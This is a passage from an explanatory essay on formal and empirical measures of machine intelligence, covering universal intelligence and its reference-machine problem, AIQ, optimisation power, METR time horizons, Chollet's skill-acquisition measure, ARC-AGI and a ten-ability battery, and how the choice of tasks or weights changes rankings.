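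Hibbard proved that the effect can be as large as anyone likes. He starts with an ordinary machine and builds a new one with three rules:

- The program "1" produces a chosen environment, such as chess.
- Any program that starts with between one and n zeros followed by a 1 runs forever.
- Any program that starts with n + 1 zeros runs on the old machine, without those zeros.

Chess now has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2. All other environments need at least n + 1 extra bits, so together they add less than 2⁻ⁿ to any agent's score. With n = 10, an agent that wins every game of chess scores at least 0.5, and one that gets no reward from chess scores less than 0.001. On this machine Deep Blue would far outscore the basic learner, reversing Legg and Hutter's order. Hibbard describes an environment, built from a table of AIXI's possible behaviour, that gives AIXI no reward for the first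 n steps and gives another agent full reward. A machine that gives this environment half the weight could rank the other agent above AIXI.

Nobody would choose these machines in good faith, but an ordinary machine also gives a few environments most of the weight. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) estimates that about 16 environments with a complexity of four bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight. A few lucky actions in those environments could outweigh good choices in all the others.

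Hibbard also questions whether Occam's razor applies here. It favours short programs as answers, but the programs in this measure are the questions. Longer ones tend to be harder, so arguably they should count for more.

### What happens if all environments count equally

Hibbard then tried a version with finitely many environments, which allows equal weights. Each environment is a finite state machine, a table that gives the next state, the observation and the reward for every combination of state and action. He includes all machines with a number of states between two limits, and divides the weight for each number of states equally among the machines of that size. Agents can have more time in larger environments, and larger environments can count for more.

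This makes the score computable, but it replaces a list of states with a much longer list of environments. For example, with two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 40²⁰, or about 10³², different ten-state machines.

Equal weights also have a more basic problem. Hibbard proved that if no environment repeats a state, and environments with the same number of states count equally, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. This is a version of the No Free Lunch theorem, by which all optimisation methods perform equally well on average over all finite problems.

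For any state and action, the proof pairs environments that are identical except that taking that action in that state gives a reward of 0 in one and 1 in the other. An agent behaves the same way in both until it receives that reward, because it has seen nothing to tell them apart. It never returns to that state, so it cannot use the reward to do better there. Each possible reward is therefore equally common at every step, whatever the agent does.

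A small example shows why learning does not help. An agent presses one of two buttons on each of two turns. Each button gives a reward of 0 or 1 on each turn, so there are 16 possible environments. One agent always presses the left button. A learning agent presses the left button first, then presses it again if the reward was 1 and switches to the right button if it was 0.

| Average total reward | Stubborn agent | Learning agent |
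|---|---|---|
| All 16 environments | 1 | 1 |
| The 4 where each button pays the same on both turns | 1 | 1.25 |
| The other 12 | 1 | 0.92 |

The learning agent gains in the four consistent environments, where the first turn is a good guide to the second, and loses the same total in the other twelve. If the four consistent environments count double, its average rises to 1.05. If the other twelve count double, its average falls to 0.96, and the stubborn agent scores higher.

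A measure over all environments therefore needs uneven weights that favour environments where the past helps predict the future. Such weights are not neutral, because they reflect an assumption about what the world is like. Kolmogorov complexity provides one set of weights, but it leaves open which machine to use.

Hibbard points out that the second law of thermodynamics prevents the physical universe from ever repeating a state, so requiring this of the environments is less artificial than it may look. People can still learn, because new situations resemble old ones. He therefore suggests writing the environments as programs of limited length in an ordinary programming language that works with numbers. Short programs of this kind tend to respond in similar ways to similar actions, as the physical world does. The measure would then favour agents suited to worlds like ours, which is probably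 what most people want from it.

### Drawing short programs at random

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ. They avoid calculating K by writing programs at random. Each extra bit halves the chance that a particular program comes up, so simple environments automatically appear more often. Their reference machine runs an extended version of BF, a language with only eight symbols. The test works like this:

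1. Draw symbols at random until the program ends.
2. Remove code that cancels itself out, and discard the program if it never reads the agent's actions or never produces any output.
3. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of steps. At each step, the program reads the agent's recent actions and returns a reward from −100 to 100 and an observation. Discard it if it needs more than 1,000 computing operations in any step.
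4. Run the program again with the sign of every reward reversed, so that an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.
5. Average the results over all the programs.

In symbols, the estimate from N programs is

$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V_{p_i}^{\pi}$$

Sampling works much better here than with randomly chosen target states, which agents could almost never reach. Every program gives the agent some score. If that score is the average reward per step, it lies between −100 and 100, so sampling 10,000 programs gives a standard error of at most one point, however many states the programs have.

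Legg and Veness used 10,000 samples for every agent except MC-AIXI, which needed far more computation. The simplest agent acted at random. The next, Freq, tracked the average reward for each action and ignored its observations. Three agents used versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action in each situation. MC-AIXI, the most advanced, is a computable approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and simulates possible futures.

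With 100,000 steps in each environment, the agents ranked in the order the researchers expected, from the random agent at the bottom to MC-AIXI at the top. With fewer steps, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, while the others kept their order. Its complex model seems to learn slowly but do better eventually. So the horizon can change a ranking here too, and testers have to decide whether to favor an agent that learns quickly or one that eventually scores higher.

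AIQ also rose steadily as MC-AIXI simulated more futures before each action. Larger models stopped helping beyond a certain size, but the researchers were not sure of this and thought that larger models might need more than the 50,000 steps allowed.

The test has several known biases. Nearly 40% of the programs that passed the initial checks had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found that programs with fewer than five did not make very interesting environments. Their method sampled more of the longer programs, whose results varied more, and corrected for this in the average. Discarding slow programs also removes some environments altogether. About 10% of programs exceeded the limit, though raising it had no measurable effect on the scores.

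The choice of reference machine is a more serious concern. A machine based on the language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one based on Prolog would favour logical rules. The researchers varied the number of symbols on BF's tape from 2 to 20, lengthened the observations, and swapped the order of observation and reward. The results stayed much the same, but these are small changes to one machine, and the researchers tried no other.

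They also had no independent measure of intelligence, so they could check the scores only against their own expectations about six agents. Those expectations are reasonable for programs of increasing sophistication, but they would be little help in ranking a person, an octopus and a language model.

### Adapting the test to the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that works for any agent, however slow or clever, and that testers can stop at any moment. They thought that simply drawing random environments would waste most of the testing time. Many simple environments pay the same whatever the agent does, and so cannot distinguish between agents. They therefore accept only environments that meet two conditions:

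- **Sensitivity to actions.** At every point, at least two courses of action within the next n steps lead to different total rewards.
- **Balance.** Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random averages zero.

In one of their examples, a robot sees a white ball and a black ball in two of three cells. It earns 1 for pressing the button that matches the white ball's cell, −1 for the black ball's cell and 0 for the empty one. The white ball is in the first cell half the time, and the black ball never is. A robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5, and one that always presses the second or the third averages −0.25. A robot that presses buttons at random averages 0, and one that follows the white ball earns 1 every time.

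The first condition allows environments in which agents can't undo their mistakes. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered using only environments in which every situation stays reachable, but mistakes in real life are often permanent. They also thought that agents in such environments would tend to be greedier and less reflective.

They replace Kolmogorov complexity with a quantity that a program can calculate:

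$$Kt^{\max}(\mu) = \min_p \left\{\, \text{length of } p + \log(\text{longest response time of } p) \,\right\}$$

The minimum is taken over all programs p that produce the environment. The response time is the number of computing operations needed to answer an action, within a fixed number of interactions. With logarithms to base 2, a program that takes 1,024 operations to respond counts as ten bits more complex than an equally long program that takes one. Counting response time also keeps very slow environments out of the test.

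The test starts with the simplest environments and very short time slots, perhaps a microsecond. It then moves on to more complex environments and longer slots, but goes back to simpler environments when the agent does badly. This avoids spending hours on tasks the agent cannot understand, or much time on tasks that are trivial for it. The score becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

A time limit lets a fast agent cheat by acting at random until its average happens to be positive and then stopping. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe ignore more of the agent's latest actions the longer it does nothing. If an agent takes ten actions in the first six seconds of a minute and then stops, only the first action counts by the end of the minute. If an agent stops for good, its score falls to zero.

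Adaptive testing also makes it important to know each environment's difficulty, since different agents face different environments. Test designers usually estimate difficulty from earlier test takers' results. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use complexity instead, so that the scale does not depend on who took the test before. But as they explain, a complex environment can be easy. Suppose everything complicated about an environment appears only after one particular sequence of ten choices between two buttons. An agent that presses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever seeing it.

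### People against a simple learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a test of this general kind to people, through an interface built for human players, and compared their results with those of Q-learning. Legg and Veness describe the test's environments as having 3, 6 or 9 randomly connected states, with a reward or punishment that moved through them along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by how much gzip, a common compression program, could shrink its description.

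The people did no better than the simplest form of Q-learning, a program that keeps a table with an entry for each action in each situation. Few would conclude that this program was as intelligent as the people. Legg and Veness suspect that this happened because the environments' simple random patterns suit algorithms better than humans. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues write that the results raise many questions, including some about the use of a universal distribution of environments.

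The explanation is plausible. With nine states, a table of every situation is short, and a program can fill it in without forgetting anything. People's knowledge of objects, space and other people doesn't help when the connections are random. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans might score no higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information. If humans score no higher, either universal intelligence is not what people usually mean by intelligence, or the weights should favour environments more like the real world.

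### Counting the help an agent needs

An agent in these tests has to pursue reward. A LessWrong contributor designed a score without this requirement. The agents have no goals of their own and cannot see the goal on which testers score them. Testers can only modify the agent or its environment, for example by retraining the agent or giving it instructions, and see whether it then does better. The contributor also suggested giving less weight to success that requires larger modifications.

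The full procedure is as follows:

1. Score the agent from 0 to 1 on every possible goal in every possible environment.
2. Make every possible modification, and score the agent again each time.
3. For each goal, find the best score that the agent achieves with modifications up to each size. This gives a curve that can only rise as the modifications get larger.
4. Multiply the curve by a weight that shrinks as modifications grow, and add up the result over all sizes.
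5. Multiply by the importance of the goal, and add up over all goals.

If $B_g(m)$ is the best score on goal g with modifications no larger than m, the result is

$$G = \sum_g w(g) \int_0^\infty v(m)\, B_g(m)\, dm$$

where w is the importance of each goal and v is the weight for each size of modification. The weather vane, which testers would have to rebuild for almost every goal, gets a low total, while an agent that needs only a short instruction each time gets a high one.

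The contributor concedes that the calculation is intractable, since there may be infinitely many goals, environments and modifications. A practical version uses a small set of goals and allows only one kind of modification. The agents' developers know the environments and the general type of goal, but not the goals themselves. Once the goals are known, a tester writes instructions for each one in a text file, which the agent can read before it starts. The tester may try many texts, and all the attempts count. The size of the file is the size of the modification, and the modification's weight declines exponentially with that size. The final score is the average over the goals.

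How quickly the weight declines can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose the weight is $v(m) = e^{-m/c}/c$, where m is the length of the instructions in bits. One agent scores 1 with at least 800 bits of instructions, or about 100 characters, and 0 with fewer. Another always scores 0.5. If c is 1,000, the first agent's weighted score is 0.45, below the second's 0.5. If c is 2,000, the first agent's score rises to 0.67, while the second's stays at 0.5.

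The practical version also loses much of what the full one was meant to measure. It does not measure what an agent could learn from retraining, and an agent that cannot read gets credit only for what it does unaided. Someone still has to choose goals that represent all the others. The score is only a lower limit, because the tester might raise it by writing a better text. File size is a crude measure of help. "Win at chess" is enough for an agent that already knows English and the rules, while another agent would need pages.

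A long enough text could contain the whole solution, leaving the agent nothing to work out. The declining weight limits the credit an agent gets for succeeding this way. But the shortest text that makes an agent succeed is much like the shortest program that produces an environment, with the agent as the reference machine. If the agent can run any program, no general method can find that text, for the same reason that none can compute K.

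One commenter compared measuring modifications to measuring a moving target and proposed holding the goals fixed and measuring how much computation, memory and time an agent needs to achieve them.

### Stating the distribution openly

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, leaves the choice of environments to whoever uses the measure, but requires them to state it. The paper defines an agent's adaptive reach as

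$$A(\pi;\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mu}\left[ S_e(\pi) \right]$$

Here μ is a probability distribution over environments or types of task, and S is the probability that the agent achieves the relevant goal in environment e. The user also has to supply the goal, which for an animal might be survival. Djordjevic argues that other definitions based on behaviour also depend on a distribution of tasks, rewards or prior assumptions, and that adaptive reach merely makes the dependence explicit.

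A toy example compares three agents that each see two bits, one that determines the right action and one that is irrelevant. The first agent learns the rule, the second memorises the right action for all four combinations, and the third remembers only the irrelevant bit. Djordjevic then tested them in 1,000 environments with one to four irrelevant bits, and counted an environment as a success if the agent reached a threshold of 0.8.

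| Agent | Correct in training | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 100% | 1.00 |
| Memorises every combination | 100% | 0.54 |
| Remembers the irrelevant bit | 50% | 0.00 |

The first two agents are indistinguishable in training, but the table of memorised answers is much less useful in new environments. A state count in one familiar puzzle cannot detect this difference. It appears here only because μ includes environments with extra bits. If μ contained only the training environment, both agents would have a reach of 1. The third agent's reach of zero depends on the threshold, since it chose correctly half the time in training.

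Several earlier measures fit this formula. Universal intelligence uses a μ that favours short programs, and replaces the probability of success with total reward. Counting reachable states uses a μ that makes every state equally likely to be the target. In the room with 20 lamps, if all 1,048,576 settings are equally likely targets, adaptive reach is the number of reachable states divided by 1,048,576, which is about 0.001 for agent A and 0.004 for agent B. If the targets specify only lamps 1 to 8, A's reach rises to 1, while B's stays at about 0.004.

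## Measuring difficulty, learning speed and breadth of ability

Testers can also avoid listing reachable states by measuring how unlikely an agent's result was, how hard a task it can manage, how fast it learns or how many kinds of ability it has. But each of these measures requires some other choice, which can also change how agents rank.

### How unlikely the result was

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how small a target an agent hits. He takes all possible outcomes, Ω, and counts those that the agent likes at least as much as the outcome x that it achieved. Its optimisation power, in bits, is

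$$OP(x) = \log_2 \frac{|\Omega|}{|\{\, y \in \Omega : y \succeq x \,\}|}$$

Suppose an agent wants as many of ten lamps lit as possible. Only one of the 1,024 possible settings has all ten lit, so an agent that produces it has reached the best 1/1,024 of the settings, which scores 10 bits. Eleven settings have at least nine lamps lit, so lighting nine scores 6.5 bits. Lighting five scores only 0.7 bits, because 638 settings are at least as good.

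Unlike a state count, optimisation power isn't affected by details that the agent doesn't care about. Adding grains of sand to the room multiplies both numbers in the fraction by the same factor, so the result stays at 10 bits.

Testers still have to define the possible outcomes, but they don't have to work out which ones the agent can reach. They could estimate the fraction by drawing outcomes at random but, as with random target states, the number of draws needed doubles with each extra bit. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for the vast majority of real problems, and offers it as a standard for judging more practical methods.

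The result also depends on what the agent wants. If it wanted the lamps off, lighting all ten is the worst outcome and scores 0 bits. Any setting scores 10 bits if we suppose that the agent wanted exactly that one. Yudkowsky raises this problem with a sequence of 30 coin flips, asking how we know that no mind wanted that particular sequence. He answers that a claim about a mind's goals and power must shorten the description of what happens next by enough to make up for the claim's own length. A goal invented to fit one random sequence fails this test because it takes as long to describe as the sequence itself.

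The formula also assumes a baseline for what would happen without the agent. The figure of 10 bits assumes that all settings are equally likely. If the wiring independently lights each lamp 90% of the time when nobody touches it, all ten light up 35% of the time, and the same result is worth only 1.5 bits. Yudkowsky points out that people often use themselves as the baseline, so a solution that is obvious to a human may seem to take no intelligence, even if no chimpanzee could find it.

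One commenter objected that the measure ignores the number of trials, so a program that tries all 1,024 settings scores the same as one that goes straight to the best. Another compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest of many peaks. The two results can be equally rare, although the second seems to take more intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that this concerns effort, which depends on the mind doing the searching. He defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, not as bits in any one domain. Quantifying that definition would require a measure of resources and a choice of domains, which the formula does not provide.

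### Success at each level of difficulty

Testers can also place tasks on a difficulty scale, such as the number of moves in the shortest solution, and see where each agent starts to fail. In 2021, researchers used such scales to separate capability, which is how hard a task an agent can manage, from generality, which is how consistently it manages easier tasks.

Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. Its generality, Γ, depends on the spread S, which shows how far its successes stray from the easy end of the scale:

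$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\, dh \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int h\,\psi(h)\, dh - \Psi^2} \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

Here are three agents that face equal numbers of tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10:

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything below 5 and nothing above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves nothing below 5 and everything above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

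All three solve half the tasks, so an average score would not distinguish them.

The two Tower of Hanoi players are also close in capability. If difficulty is the length of the shortest route and every length counts equally, the clumsy player, who knows every route but fumbles one move in ten, has a capability of 7.1 and a generality of 0.19. The careful player never moves the largest disk, but has a capability of 6.7 and a generality of 0.88. Its generality is high because every arrangement it can reach is at most seven moves away and every one it cannot reach is at least eight, so it fails only at tasks this scale rates as hard. A scale that rated moving the largest disk as easy would expose the gap in its ability.

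The researchers tried the measures on people, animals and programs. Among 496 people who solved mazes, capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03). In a test of continuing or completing letter series, two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but were less general than most of the 48 people. The programs failed on easy series that followed other patterns.

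The choice of difficulty scale can change which agent ranks first. The researchers compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species, and rated how hard each flower is to classify on two scales. The first scale was the share of the flower's ten most similar flowers that belong to another species. The second was the number of conditions a decision tree needs to classify the flower. The most capable program was a neural network on the first scale and a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, on the second. The most general program also differed between the two scales.

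### Difficulty in hours of human work

Working time gives a single scale for tasks as different as fixing a bug and training a neural network. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it to measure an agent's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

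1. Skilled professionals attempt each task. The geometric mean of the successful attempts gives the task's length, and METR uses expert estimates where it has no reliable times.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length t:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

4. The 50% horizon, h, is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. The constant β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

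An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

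An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the required reliability. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours but an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 3 minutes. A curve through those two points is so flat that it gives the agent a 27% chance of completing a 100-hour task and puts its 99% horizon at about nine seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and would be very sensitive to faulty ones. The February figures predate a correction METR made to its calculations in March.

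The tasks have become too easy for newer models. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, but even then the latest models could do all but a few. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The models fail so few tasks that a handful determine where the curve falls. In November, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did less well where the work required judgement. In one task, they designed new tests of AI models, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

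A time horizon also depends on whose time the testers measure. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, like new employees, so they probably take longer than someone who knows the project. Averaging only the successful attempts may lower the measured time, because the slowest people may be the ones who give up.

METR sensibly doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. The rule prevents anyone from inflating a score with trivial repetition, the way grains of sand inflate a state count.

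The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks unaided. In October 2026, they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

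Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do in practice. OpenAI's figures suggest a 50% horizon of only a few hours on its own work, well below what Opus 4.6 had reached on METR's tasks eight months earlier. But the two organisations used different tasks and judged success differently, so the gap mainly shows that a time horizon depends on the set of tasks as well as the agent, which is consistent with METR's own warnings.

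Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measures of AI capability are usually good enough to rank models, but that none has a unit that always represents the same improvement, as a degree always represents the same change in temperature. Better tasks would not solve this problem. An agent whose horizon doubles from one hour to two may have improved more or less than one whose horizon doubles from ten hours to twenty. State counts have the same weakness, because a single good idea can multiply them enormously.

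### Learning speed

An agent may succeed at a long task because it has practised thousands of similar ones. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On his view, a chess program that has played millions of games is skilled, but its skill alone is not evidence of intelligence.

Chollet's formula starts from the shortest program that would perform a task well enough, and expresses three quantities as fractions of that program's length:

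- **Priors (P).** How much of the program is already in the system before it starts to learn.
- **Experience (E).** How much new and relevant information the system receives while it learns. If it fails to absorb something and meets it again, the information counts twice.
- **Generalisation difficulty (GD).** How much of the program remains to be worked out, given the system's starting state and the simplest solution to the training examples.

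A system's intelligence over a set of tasks is then

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{Avg}}\left[\, \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \,\right]$$

θ is the required level of skill at task T, and ω is the value that the testers place on reaching it. The sum covers every course of training C that gets the system to that level, weighted by its probability P_C.

Suppose the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, half of it goes beyond the training examples, and two learners each start with 100 bits of it. The quick learner needs 200 bits of experience, so its fraction is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.2), or 1.67. The slow learner needs 700 bits, so its fraction is 0.63. A third system has 900 bits of the program built in. That leaves at most 100 bits to work out, so its fraction cannot exceed 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, even if it needs no experience.

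Unlike a state count, the formula therefore gives almost no credit to a player who starts with a complete table of moves for the Tower of Hanoi.

No program can calculate the score in general, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, which also makes universal intelligence uncomputable. Testers would need these lengths for every task, every system and every step of every course of training. They would also have to choose the tasks, the value of each and the required level of skill.

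In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares learning efficiency with five other definitions of intelligence and prefers one that combines predicting the future with benefiting from the predictions. Chen warns against terms that mean different things for people and machines, such as "memory". "Experience" may be another, because it is hard to say how many bits of relevant information a person has received by the age of twenty, or how to compare them with a language model's training text.

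### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed tests to keep priors and experience small and equal, rather than calculate them. In the first version, each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in each pair follows from the first by a rule, and the test taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. The rules draw only on knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which people seem to have from an early age. A 30 × 30 grid with ten colours can have 10⁹⁰⁰ patterns, and only one is correct, but testers can compare an answer with the correct grid without listing the others.

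The score doesn't measure what a system needed to succeed, though. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model trained only on ARC data and built around the structure of the grids, so its designers had in effect supplied some of the priors. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in the first version, which matches some much larger models, but only about 17% in the second. Systems have since scored highly on the second version too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry in that year's competition solved 91.25% of the private tasks, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

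The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and measures learning more directly. It puts the agent in a small game without stating the rules or the goal. The agent has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, and testers can count the actions it uses. People can solve all the games.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On average it used 51.7% fewer, as ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan.

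The score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write, while the other, called a provider adapter, also preserves its earlier reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

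Maximum effort ranks first with one harness and high effort with the other, although the differences in the last column are small. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With its earlier reasoning preserved, the model solved all six levels of one game, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

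This is again the problem of separating mind from body. The standard harness handicaps the agent if a memory of its own reasoning is part of its mind, but if that memory is a tool, all agents should have the same one. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter by December. The best entry in the offline competition reached 72.56%.

A perfect score means the test can no longer rank the best agents by how much they solve, though it could still compare how many actions they use. The score does not show how efficiently Astra learned, in Chollet's sense, because the action count starts when the game does and leaves out everything the model learned in training. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, also says that solving ARC-AGI-3 does not prove that a system has general intelligence. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows the cost per task as another measure of efficiency.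 With the standard harness, Astra also did better on this measure at higher effort. The whole test cost about $26,000 at maximum effort and $48,000 at medium, because the model needed fewer actions at maximum effort.

### Ten abilities

Psychologists measure breadth by testing many abilities separately. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did the same for AI models in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human abilities by how people's results on different tests correlate. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 represents the level of a well-educated adult.

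| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models are much better at some of these abilities, so its score of 57 is weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026.

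Equal weighting is a choice, but no other weights would put GPT-5 behind the other model, because it scores at least as well on every ability. The weights affect only the size of its lead, since the gap ranges from 9 points against 8 for knowledge to 7 against 0 for reasoning. Testers can rank two agents without agreeing on what matters most whenever one matches or beats the other on every item.

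The ranking of two agents can depend on how testers combine their scores. Suppose one agent scores 10 on nine abilities and zero on a tenth, storing memories, while another scores 8 on all ten. The first has the higher total, 90 to 80, but if the testers multiply the scores instead of adding them, it gets zero and the second ranks higher. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a model with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia.

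Instead of a list of states, the battery uses ten headings with a set of test questions under each. The headings come from research on people. Abilities that occur together in people may not occur together in machines, and a machine may have useful abilities that no human test covers.

### How the choice of tasks changes a ranking

The time horizon is a rare case in which testers changed the tasks but kept the method. On the original set of tasks, the first version of GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 5 minutes, and the version from November 2023 had one of 9 minutes. On the larger set of 2026, both have a horizon of 4 minutes, so the newer version's lead of almost a factor of two disappeared. At 80% reliability on that set, the older version is slightly ahead, with 37 seconds against 34.

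The comparison between the best models of 2025 depended on only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range where those models differed. Most of the tasks that took two to four hours were about cybersecurity, and Claude Opus 4.5 did badly there. A company could therefore raise its model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity. *How to game the METR plot* adds that, given the curve METR assumes, a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to continue the upward trend. Estimates from WeirdML, a different set of machine-learning tasks, showed horizons almost four times as long as METR's but growing at a similar rate. Growth rates may therefore depend less on the choice of tasks than horizons do.

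Even a fair choice of tasks leaves sampling error. Suppose one agent would solve 60% of all possible tasks and another 55%. If each takes its own random test of 100 tasks, the weaker agent gets the higher score about one time in five, and with 1,000 tasks, about one time in a hundred. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces the error if they tend to find the same ones hard.

Developers of shortened benchmarks try to choose the most informative questions instead of picking them at random. In 2024, Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues showed that 100 well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a language model's score on a popular test of about 14,000 questions, with an average error of around two percentage points. That is accurate enough to rank models whose scores are ten points apart, but not models one point apart. The method uses other models' past results to decide which questions are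 informative, so it may misjudge a new model with an unusual pattern of failures.

Test designers usually drop questions that everyone answers correctly, because they do not help to rank the people or models tested so far. But those questions show when a system is only a specialist. Without the easy letter series, the programs that relied on arithmetic progressions would have looked as general as their human competitors.
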